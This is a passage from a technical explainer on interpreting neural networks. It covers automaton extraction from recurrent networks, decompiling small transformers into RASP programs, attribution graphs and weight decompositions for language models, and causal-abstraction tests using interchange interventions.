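A loan application has a fixed list of features, so one table or tree can cover every applicant. Text, computer code and payment histories can be any length, so an explanation of a whole model that reads them needs a procedure that works at every length.

Suppose the bank also has a network that reads an applicant's monthly payments and flags anyone who has ever missed two in a row. Two years of payments allow about 16.8 million different histories, and a tree that tests each of the 24 months has no test for the 25th. A finite automaton handles all of them with three states. It reads one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state:

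| Current state | Next state after "paid" | Next state after "missed" | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | late | no |
| late | clear | flagged | no |
| flagged | flagged | flagged | yes |

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state vector, a list of numbers that is all it carries forward. Older extraction methods divided the possible vectors into regions and treated each region as a state of an automaton. If the vector has 50 numbers, even halving each number's range gives 2^50 regions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this approach in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

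Their own method relies on L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** does the network accept this sequence? Running the network gives the answer.
- **Equivalence query:** does this automaton agree with the network on every sequence? If not, L* needs a counterexample.

L* keeps two histories in the same state until it finds a continuation that separates them. For example, "paid" and "missed" both leave an applicant unflagged. If the next payment is missed, only the applicant with the "missed" history is flagged, so the two histories need different states.

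Nobody can test an automaton against a network on infinitely many sequences, so Weiss and co-authors approximate the equivalence query. They group the network's state vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and build a second, rough automaton from them. They then run the network on any sequence that the two automata classify differently. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process ends when the two automata are equivalent or time runs out. Every counterexample is genuine, but two equivalent automata may both differ from the network.

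The method found the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven simple languages that researchers often use as tests. A language here is any set of strings, such as all strings of balanced brackets. The method also exposed errors in networks that looked perfect. One network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings as balanced or unbalanced. Nearly every counterexample led L* to an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, but the second-to-last was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. A random search with the same time limit found no such string.

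Another network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which don't contain an @ sign. But the method never produced a readable automaton for this network. Its best attempt after almost three minutes had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

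An extracted automaton mainly describes a network's behaviour. L* searches for the smallest automaton that fits, and each language an automaton can recognise has only one smallest automaton, so two networks that accept the same strings yield the same one. The automaton also shows that some of a recurrent network's internal states must differ, because if two histories produced the same state vector, the network would classify every continuation of them the same way. A network that matches the payment automaton exactly must therefore have different vectors for "clear", "late" and "flagged". The automaton shows which histories the network must distinguish, but not how it stores or updates that information.

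### RASP, a language for transformers

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the input, rather than a single state that it updates from symbol to symbol. An attention head updates each position's vector using a weighted average of information from other positions. An MLP, a small network inside the transformer, then transforms each vector separately.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a programming language around these operations in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). It is called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) and has three main instructions:

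- **Select** compares positions in pairs and records which pairs meet a condition.
- **Aggregate** averages the values at the positions that each position has selected.
- **Elementwise operations** apply a function to each position separately.

In RASP, select and aggregate together roughly correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations correspond to MLPs (*Tracr*, 2023). To reverse a word, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies its letter. To find the share of a's in a word, each position selects every position and averages a value that is 1 for "a" and 0 for other letters. For "banana" the result is 0.5. Neither program specifies a word length.

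*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes that a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. This raises the question of whether the successful transformers actually run such programs.

*Tracr* introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Recovering a program from weights is harder. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to do this, but the weights came from that compiler, so a program was certain to exist. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from transformers that were trained on examples rather than compiled.

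### Step 1: rewriting the transformer exactly

Huang and co-authors use their own dialect, D-RASP. In RASP, one position either selects another or doesn't. In D-RASP, select gives each pair of positions a score, and aggregate turns the scores into weights, as a real attention head does. A further instruction, project, turns a variable into a score for each possible next token. (A token is one symbol of the input, such as a letter or a number.)

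A D-RASP program starts with two variables, which record the token at each position and the position's number. The transformer mixes the two from the start. If tᵢ stands for the token at position i and pᵢ for the position's number, the transformer's first vector is E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ, where E and P are learned matrices. An attention head scores the pair of positions i and s as

score(i, s) = (E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E·tₛ + P·pₛ)

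where Q and K are the head's own learned matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, for token with token, token with position, position with token and position with position. The first is

tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tₛ

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token. An entry might show how strongly "q" attends to "u". The size of the transformer's internal vectors no longer matters, nor does the meaning of their individual numbers, which people usually can't interpret.

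Each term becomes a select instruction, and the same expansion works for later layers. Layer normalisation stops the terms from separating, because it divides each vector by a quantity that depends on the vector itself. The method therefore assumes that a fixed number can replace this quantity with almost no effect on the outputs. If this assumption holds, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

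The program can be very long because every route information can take through the network gets its own variable. If each layer has four heads and each MLP is split into a separate function for each of its inputs, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Two variables become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a select instruction for every pair of variables. The program for a transformer with four heads per layer therefore grows from 56 lines with one layer to 16,201,616 lines with four.

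### Step 2: finding a small program inside the large one

To shorten the program, the method looks for connections the transformer doesn't need. It replaces the value a connection carries with a constant and checks how much the output probabilities change. It jointly learns which connections to cut and which constants to use, balancing the change in the outputs against the number of connections left. It avoids writing out all 16 million lines by first cutting connections between whole heads and MLPs, then single routes, then single pairs of variables in the attention scores.

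Next, the method tries to replace each learned matrix or function with a simple primitive from a list, such as "the same token" or "one position earlier". If no primitive works, it pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. The two match on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that the task scores. This is fidelity as used throughout this report, with a strict definition of "the same output".

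### Two extracted programs

One task is to find the most frequent letter in a string. After the letters o, b, r, o and a separator, the transformer should output "o". Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line translations shrink to equivalent programs of three lines. In simplified notation:

1. shares = aggregate(token), with equal weights
2. scores = project(shares), using the identity matrix for letters
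3. prediction = softmax(scores)

At the separator, the program has read six tokens: a start marker, the four letters and the separator. Line 1 gives "o" a share of 2/6, and "b" and "r" 1/6 each. Line 2 multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and ignores the two markers. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives nearly all the probability to "o".

The program is a model-level explanation. Running it on one string also gives an instance-level explanation, in this case that the transformer chose "o" because "o" had twice the share of any other letter.

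The second program copies a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. It has seven lines. Suppose the input is 1, 3, 4, 2 and the transformer has already written 1 and 3 after the separator:

| Lines | What they do | Result when the current token is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | store the previous token at every position | the position of 4 stores "3" |
| 3–4 | find the position whose stored token equals the current token, and fetch its own token | fetch 4 |
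| 5 | give the fetched token a high score | 4 gets a high score |
| 6 | give the end marker a small advantage | too small to matter here |
| 7 | turn the scores into probabilities | output 4 |

At the separator, a special case in line 3 finds the first number. After the final 2, the program fetches the separator, which line 5 ignores, so line 6 makes the program output the end marker. Researchers had already found this copying mechanism in language models, where they call it an induction head. Here the method found it automatically, and a primitive could replace each learned matrix.

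The program also shows when copying should fail. In the list 5, 7, 5, 8, two positions store a 5, so after writing 5 the program can't determine whether 7 or 8 comes next. A transformer that copies lists with repeated numbers would need another method. When Huang and co-authors trained transformers to copy random strings of two symbols, even the best one failed on all inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

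A third program recognises brackets nested at most four deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers among the tokens so far. There is only one start marker, so its share represents a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share. The smallest automaton for the same language has one state for each depth from 0 to 4, and one for strings that have already broken the rules. Both describe the language perfectly, but only the program resembles this transformer's internal computation.

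### When decompilation succeeds

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A model generalised if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. The table covers the best model for each task:

| Type of task | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
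| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The same pattern appears between models trained on the same task, so task difficulty can't fully explain it. Two transformers, one with two layers and one with four, learned to copy lists of unique numbers perfectly up to length 50. The method decompiled the two-layer model, which was still right on 99.1% of the longest inputs, but failed on the four-layer model, which got all of them wrong. It also failed on an earlier checkpoint of the two-layer model, which was right on 99.9% of short inputs but only 81.0% of the longest.

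The link between generalisation and successful decompilation is less exact when models of the same kind start from different random weights. Ten transformers learned to copy lists in which only pairs of neighbouring numbers are unique. All ten generalised, but the method decompiled only seven. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten models generalised, but the method decompiled two.

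One possible reason for the failures is that the program has to match a model's erratic errors on long inputs. Huang and co-authors tested this with six models that were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 but failed on longer ones. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the models, but they still found no short program for the other three.

"Decompiled" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the counts in the table depend mainly on whether a transformer with simplified layer normalisation still matches the original, before any primitives are substituted. Some of the published programs fall below the 90% threshold after the substitution. One program for counting drops from 94% to 86%, and one for the interleaved votes from 92% to 80%, although both tasks also have a program that stays above the threshold. Across all the published programs,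 primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs. For the rest, the explanation depends on a person interpreting a matrix or sample inputs and outputs. In the sorting program, for example, people had to work out from a heat map that each position favours the smallest number larger than its own.

### Programs and circuits

Researchers more often explain a transformer with a circuit, a small part of the network's graph of connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. A circuit shows which parts matter, but not what each one computes. It also usually applies only to inputs of one length and one template, as do attribution graphs for single prompts in language models.

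When a transformer copies a list, the next number to copy can be anywhere in the list, so a circuit that covers many lists has to connect the output to every position. A circuit for lists of four numbers has no connection for a fifth. The program, by contrast, covers all positions at all lengths with one select instruction, because the position is a variable.

A program can also leave out differences between models that don't affect the algorithm. Ten transformers were trained from different random starting points to find the most frequent letter. After pruning, they gave seven different graphs and only one program, because they used different heads to do the same thing. But nine decompiled models that reversed lists gave four different programs.

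### Whether the model runs the program

A short program that gives the right outputs does not show that a transformer runs it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) relies on a theorem that any language recognised by a transformer with fixed numerical precision also has a program of the same depth in C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) uses C-RASP programs as surrogates for transformers, which, like other surrogates, describe only behaviour. It checks automatically whether two programs are equivalent, although no algorithm can do this in every case.

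A plausible program can also misdescribe how a trained model works. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that RASP's developers compared their programs with the attention of transformers trained on the same tasks, and that the two matched only partially for string reversal.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence, because they derive each program from the transformer's weights. Every select instruction that remains in the program belongs to a particular head, and the first translation is exact if the assumption about layer normalisation holds. They call their results the most direct evidence so far that transformers run simple RASP programs. This claim seems fair for the copying and most-frequent-letter programs, but two gaps remain between program and model.

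The pruning shows that the remaining parts are sufficient, but the deleted parts may still contribute. Suppose a transformer contained loan networks A and B side by side and approved an applicant if either did. Pruning could delete B and return a program for A that matched every decision but left out half of what the model does. Minimal sufficient reasons leave out features in the same way. Repeated pruning runs suggest that the choice of parts is rarely arbitrary. For 17 of 21 models, every successful run kept either part of the published graph or all of it plus more. But all these runs favour small programs, so they could omit the same backup mechanism.

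The method also changes the transformer while simplifying it. It trains the constants that replace deleted connections and the constants in layer normalisation to keep the outputs the same, and it refits some MLPs, so the program strictly describes this modified network. The final comparison covers only outputs. A stronger test would change an intermediate value, such as the "previous token" stored in the copying model, and check whether the original transformer's output changes as the program predicts.

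Different programs for the same task can produce different internal values in a network. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They measured how well the internal values of one network predict those of another, on a scale where 1 means that the comparison can't distinguish two groups of networks. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and sorting programs compared with counting programs scored 0.01. The internal values thus contain information about the algorithm that the outputs lack. But these networks came from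 known programs, and Sun and Toneva warn that even a successful match between an algorithm and a trained network doesn't guarantee that the network implements it.

A failed decompilation is even weaker evidence that no program exists. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, where the model was right on every test input. A short program for depth 3 exists, since replacing the 4 in the depth-4 program with a 3 produces one. The attempt failed because simplifying layer normalisation changed the model's outputs. This model may compute the answer differently, or it may run a similar program in a form that the method can't translate. Huang and colleagues regard failures on models that don't generalise as a discovery about those models. Such models may well rely on a collection of heuristics rather than a short program, but the depth-3 case shows that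 a failure alone can't establish this.

### Larger models

The transformers in these experiments had at most four layers, and each learned a single artificial task. They all used learned absolute position encodings, like those in GPT-2 (2019). Huang and co-authors think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because a language model learns grammar, facts and many other things. Such a model might still contain short programs for particular subtasks. The best evidence for this is the induction heads in real language models, which work like the copying program.

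Newer designs would need a new translation. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (November 2026) builds exact circuits into the weights of pretrained language models, the reverse of extracting them. It points out that earlier RASP compilers assume absolute positions and no normalisation, whereas current models encode positions by rotating vectors and normalise vectors at every layer. Both features would also be obstacles to a D-RASP translation. The paper also mentions Sparse Weight Decomposition, which extracts circuits from models including Qwen 3.5, a recent language model. Turning those circuits into programs that cover inputs of every length would take a further step.

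## Language models: tracing one prompt and describing the model

A whole language model is unlikely to run one short program, so researchers mostly explain its outputs one prompt at a time. They often use an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced one another and the output on that prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

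### Building an attribution graph

Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a much wider layer that learns to produce the same outputs while keeping nearly all of its units at zero. Researchers call these units features, although they lie inside the model, unlike the features of a loan applicant. Training minimises

(error in reproducing the MLP outputs) + λ × (penalty for active features)

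In the 2025 paper, each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, which makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features of the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of its computation.

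The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. To get closer to the original on one particular prompt, the method takes these steps:

1. **Correct the errors.** It adds whatever the transcoder's output lacks on this prompt. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no explanation.
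2. **Freeze the non-linear parts.** It fixes the attention patterns at their values on this prompt. It does the same for the quantities that layer normalisation divides by.
3. **Compute the edges.** The edge from feature s to feature t is (activation of s) × w(s, t), where w(s, t) measures how strongly the output of s feeds the input of t along all the frozen paths. The edges into t add up to its input, and t is active if this exceeds a threshold.
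4. **Prune.** It keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.
5. **Group.** Researchers merge features that play the same role on the prompt. When the model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D.
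6. **Label.** They name each feature after the texts on which it is active or the tokens it makes more likely.

After step 1, the outputs match exactly whatever the transcoder has learned, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the model's real mechanism.

The result is partly symbolic because its nodes are discrete and named, so a reader can follow a path from the prompt to the answer. But the edges are numbers that add up rather than rules with conditions, and each feature can be more or less active. The names are also approximate. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", because the texts they looked at fitted both descriptions.

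### How the model adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains several parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On other paths, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate features for a sum of about 92. Together, the paths produce 95.

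The "6 + 9" feature is necessary because of how features combine their inputs. Each number contributes separately, so a feature's input for x + y has the form u(x) + v(y). Suppose one feature should detect, in a single step, that a sum is 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. However,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right does too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs of digits.

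To test the graph, Ameisen and co-authors reversed the sign of some features' activations in the original model:

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| final 6 | the model answers 98 |
| final 9 | the model answers 91 |
| "6 + 9" | the probability spreads over a range of about five numbers |
| approximate size of the inputs | size features weaken, final-digit features hardly change |

The first answer keeps the correct tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always its new value. The tests were also lenient, since the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

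### Why freezing limits the graph to one prompt

The unit that computed "a and (b or c)" in an earlier example had the input 2.1a + 1.9b + 1.4c. For an applicant with an income (a) and a guarantor (c) but no clean record (b), the three terms contribute 2.1, 0 and 1.4. These contributions explain the decision for that applicant only. The second term contributes 0 here, but its weight of 1.9 would matter for an applicant with a clean record. The weights apply to every applicant, so they belong to a model-level explanation.

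Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use transcoders to make the same separation in language models. When no attention lies between two features, the contribution of one to the other is

(activation of the source) × (output vector of the source · input vector of the target)

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second is fixed by the weights. Experiments on one prompt can't separate them. For example, a test might show that a feature for Polish last names activates a later feature, but not whether English last names also activate it or whether Polish names always do. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same split to a model of biological cells. It also calls the transcoder's features "input-invariant", which is misleading because their activations still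 change with the input.

When information passes through attention, the connecting weight depends on the prompt because it includes how strongly one position attends to another. A frozen graph also doesn't show why the model attended there. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the important step, that the model attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt". The D-RASP program for copying lists includes this step explicitly. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

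### Weights that hold for every prompt

A model-level version of the graph needs connections that don't depend on any prompt. The fixed factor in the formula above, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, is a candidate, but it connects almost every pair of features because millions of features write to and read from vectors with far fewer dimensions. Many of these connections are interference, which can be strong even between two features that are never active together. For example, many of the strongest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games.

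One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight from i to j = V(i, j) × E[activation of i × activation of j] / E[activation of j]

Here E is the average over many texts. A strong connection between features that never occur together drops to zero, and the connections of the game feature become much easier to interpret. However, the correction can turn a tiny weight into an important one just because two features often occur together. It can also miss inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters. The weights also leave out everything that passes through attention.

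Global weights worked better on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections between features made sense. For example, features for a final digit of 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". These connections describe how the model adds in general, but as many heuristics that build on one another, without "a coherent procedural program". For the model as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues concede that they offer only a "locally valid attribution graph".

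Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a one-layer transformer whose 2.9 million weights expand to about 331 million virtual ones. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", a continuation that never follows "IN" in the training data, so it can only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats. But removing 85% still leaves about 50 million weights, far more than the original model has, and nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights improved predictions on average. Turner and co-authors conclude that removing interference isn't enough, and that a short description would need a better choice of building blocks.

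### Decomposing the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for such building blocks in the weights. A transcoder is a new network that imitates part of the model, and it may compute the same outputs differently. Their method instead writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

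Each subcomponent detects one direction V in the incoming vector and writes one direction U in response. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents are necessary for each input. Training favours decompositions in which only a few subcomponents are necessary for each input and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination, with little effect on the output. To enforce this, training searches for the removals that change the output most.

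A much weaker requirement would be that the needed subcomponents give the right output on their own. But then someone could invent a separate component for each of the 16 loan applicants, each producing the correct decision for its own applicant. All 16 explanations would be perfect, yet together they would be only a lookup table. The stricter rule excludes this, because the other applicants' components must not change the decision when they are present. If prompt x₁ needs the set S₁ and prompt x₂ needs S₂, then the combined set must work for both:

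f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

Explanations of single prompts could then add up to an explanation of the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average token needed 205. Many had recognisable roles, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. One group moved information about opening brackets to later positions. On the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing two subcomponents together lowered this to 4.6% and made other closing symbols more likely. The model seemed to retain the information that something had to be closed, but not which kind of bracket.

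The decomposition is far from exact. With every unneeded subcomponent removed, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of removals made the model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical, and a search 16 times as long raised the divergence to 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust the decomposition must be for explanations of single prompts to combine into a description of the model.

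The size of an explanation also depends on how it is tested. A graph of 14 subcomponents reproduced the bracket prediction when all the others were off, but failed when a search could switch some of the others partly back on. The graph that still reproduced the prediction under a short search had 158 subcomponents.

These graphs are still instance-level explanations, although the subcomponents belong to the whole model. Nobody can calculate the output from the graph alone because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, an edge shows how strongly one part influenced another on this prompt, but not the function that connects them. A model-level account would need that function, including what happens at the non-linear steps.

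The subcomponents can still guide changes to the model, as knowledge of the hidden units did for the bank's engineer. The researchers made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces by changing what one subcomponent writes. Conventional training on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked a favourable case.

### Describing graphs automatically

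Grouping and labelling take a lot of work. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a report that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended attribution graphs to a model that also processes images, but still relied on human experts to group the features.

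*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. It traces ordinary MLP neurons, without a transcoder. For each neuron on each prompt, it records how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons for which both records are similar. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's records from the description alone. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

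On eight groups that people had selected, an expert's descriptions of the input side scored 0.78 on average and the language model's scored 0.77. On the output side, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison favours the language model because its score is the best of 20 attempts. The scores measure how well a description fits the prompts in the dataset, so a description could score highly and still be wrong for other prompts.

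Arora and colleagues applied the whole pipeline to Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Earlier studies had found that models first recall the state and then its capital. ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 groups, and the researchers switched off one group at a time:

| Group switched off | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| none | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
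| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

These results fit the labels. With the first group switched off, the model named the state instead of its capital, and with the second switched off, its predictions were less specific to the intended state. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

### From many prompts to a general claim

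A feature's label that fits one prompt may not fit others. In the Dallas graph for another model, Gemma-2-2B, one feature was most active on the word "is". Birardi and Paulo ran related prompts and found it active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". The feature seems to prepare the model to write "capital", which nobody could have seen from the first prompt alone.

Features can also be too specific to support a general claim. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A group labelled "say 'during'" can therefore consist of different features on each prompt, and a rule about the group partly reflects how the features were grouped.

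Averaging many graphs loses information too. In loan network B, some approvals go through the unit "a and b" and others through "a and c". The average of one graph of each kind shows both paths at half strength, so a reader could not tell whether approval needs both paths or only one.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) works at the level of a task, between a single prompt and the whole model. Its method learns a single ranking of a model's components for a task, such as answering multiple-choice questions, so that the top-ranked components preserve the model's answers at any cut-off. It leads a public benchmark for locating such components, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, and its rankings partly transfer to related tasks. A ranking, like a globally sufficient set of features, shows which parts matter but not how they combine.

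Birardi and Paulo tested how far their own groups generalise. They suppressed the features for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched. For example, they tried to make it name the capital of a different state:

| Question | Pairs tested | Switched, labelled groups | Switched, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
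| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels capture something causal, since random features almost never worked. But success ranged from 19% to 78% across the four questions, even though they all have the same two-step form. Each pair also counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, with the strength adjusted for each pair. A claim such as "the model finds the intermediate fact and then the answer" may be right for most states and still be wrong for most paintings.

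### When no short description exists

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of language models to biology, because the models' mechanisms emerge without anyone designing them. If a model consists of millions of heuristics that apply in different situations, an accurate account of the whole model will be long. Only a small fraction of them are active on a single prompt, so a short explanation can still be accurate. This is why the graph for 36 + 59 is readable, whereas the global graph for addition in the 18-layer model has 2,931 features.

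Often we also need to explain a single output, such as a model's dangerous advice. ADAG found groups of neurons for which changing the activation made such advice much more or less common. A graph can suggest what to test on other prompts, but it can't establish what those tests will show.

Tracing works worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. A graph of active features also leaves out features that matter because they are inactive. For example, recognising a famous name switches off "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael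 Batkin" to find these features.

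## Testing whether a symbolic account matches a model's internal structure

A formula can reproduce every output of a model and still describe steps the model does not perform. Researchers can test for this by changing a value inside the model and checking whether the output changes as the formula predicts. These tests rest on causal abstraction, a relation between an algorithm and a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this relation as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

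To relate the two, a researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units in the network, and specifies how to translate the units' values into the variable's value. Some units may stay unassigned. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it, the algorithm abstracts the network if changes have matching effects at both levels:

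translate(run(network, change)) = run(algorithm, translate(change))

When nothing is changed, this equation covers the model's ordinary outputs, so the algorithm must also reproduce them perfectly. The changes test whether the algorithm matches the model's internal structure.

### Networks A and B under the test

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which takes the new value from a second input:

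1. Run the network on a source input and record the values of the units that supposedly hold the variable.
2. Run the network on a base input, but replace those units' values with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Suppose we hypothesize that a loan network first computes H = "b or c" (clean record or guarantor), then approves the applicant if a (sufficient income) and H are both true. The source is an applicant with only a clean record, so H is 1. The base is an applicant with only a sufficient income, so H is 0 and the network refuses the loan. If the base's H is replaced with the source's, the hypothesized algorithm predicts approval.

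| | Network A: "b or c", copy of a | Network B: "a and b", "a and c" |
|---|---|---|
| Source (a=0, b=1, c=0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Base (a=1, b=0, c=0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Base with H from the source | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Output after the swap | approve | refuse |

Network A approves, as predicted. In network B, both hidden units are at 0 for the source applicant, so inserting either or both of their values changes nothing, and B still refuses. The hypothesis is therefore wrong about B's steps, although it predicts B's ordinary decisions for all 16 applicants. This one intervention distinguishes the two networks, which the full table of applicants could not do.

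A real network rarely passes every such test, so researchers use a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a network:

IIA = (pairs of base and source for which the outputs agree after the swap) / (all pairs)

Without the postcode there are eight applicants and 64 pairs. Network A agrees with the algorithm on all 64. Network B agrees on 44, an IIA of 69%, if one of its hidden units stands for H, and on 40 if both do together. Like fidelity, IIA means little without a baseline. A unit with no connection to the output would agree on 52 pairs, because most swaps should not alter the decision, so Network B scores below that baseline in both cases.

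*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a similar case. A small network gives the right output on all four of its possible inputs, but its IIA is 81.25% because six of 32 swaps produce the wrong result. After one training update on the swaps themselves, the network gets all 32 right, and its ordinary outputs stay the same.

The test can also expose a backup mechanism that pruning would miss, as in the earlier example of a network that contains A and B side by side and approves if either does. If the base applicant has an income and a clean record, and we insert H = 0 into A's half, the algorithm predicts a refusal, but B's half still approves. The combined network fails the test on six of the 64 pairs.

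### Variables spread over many units

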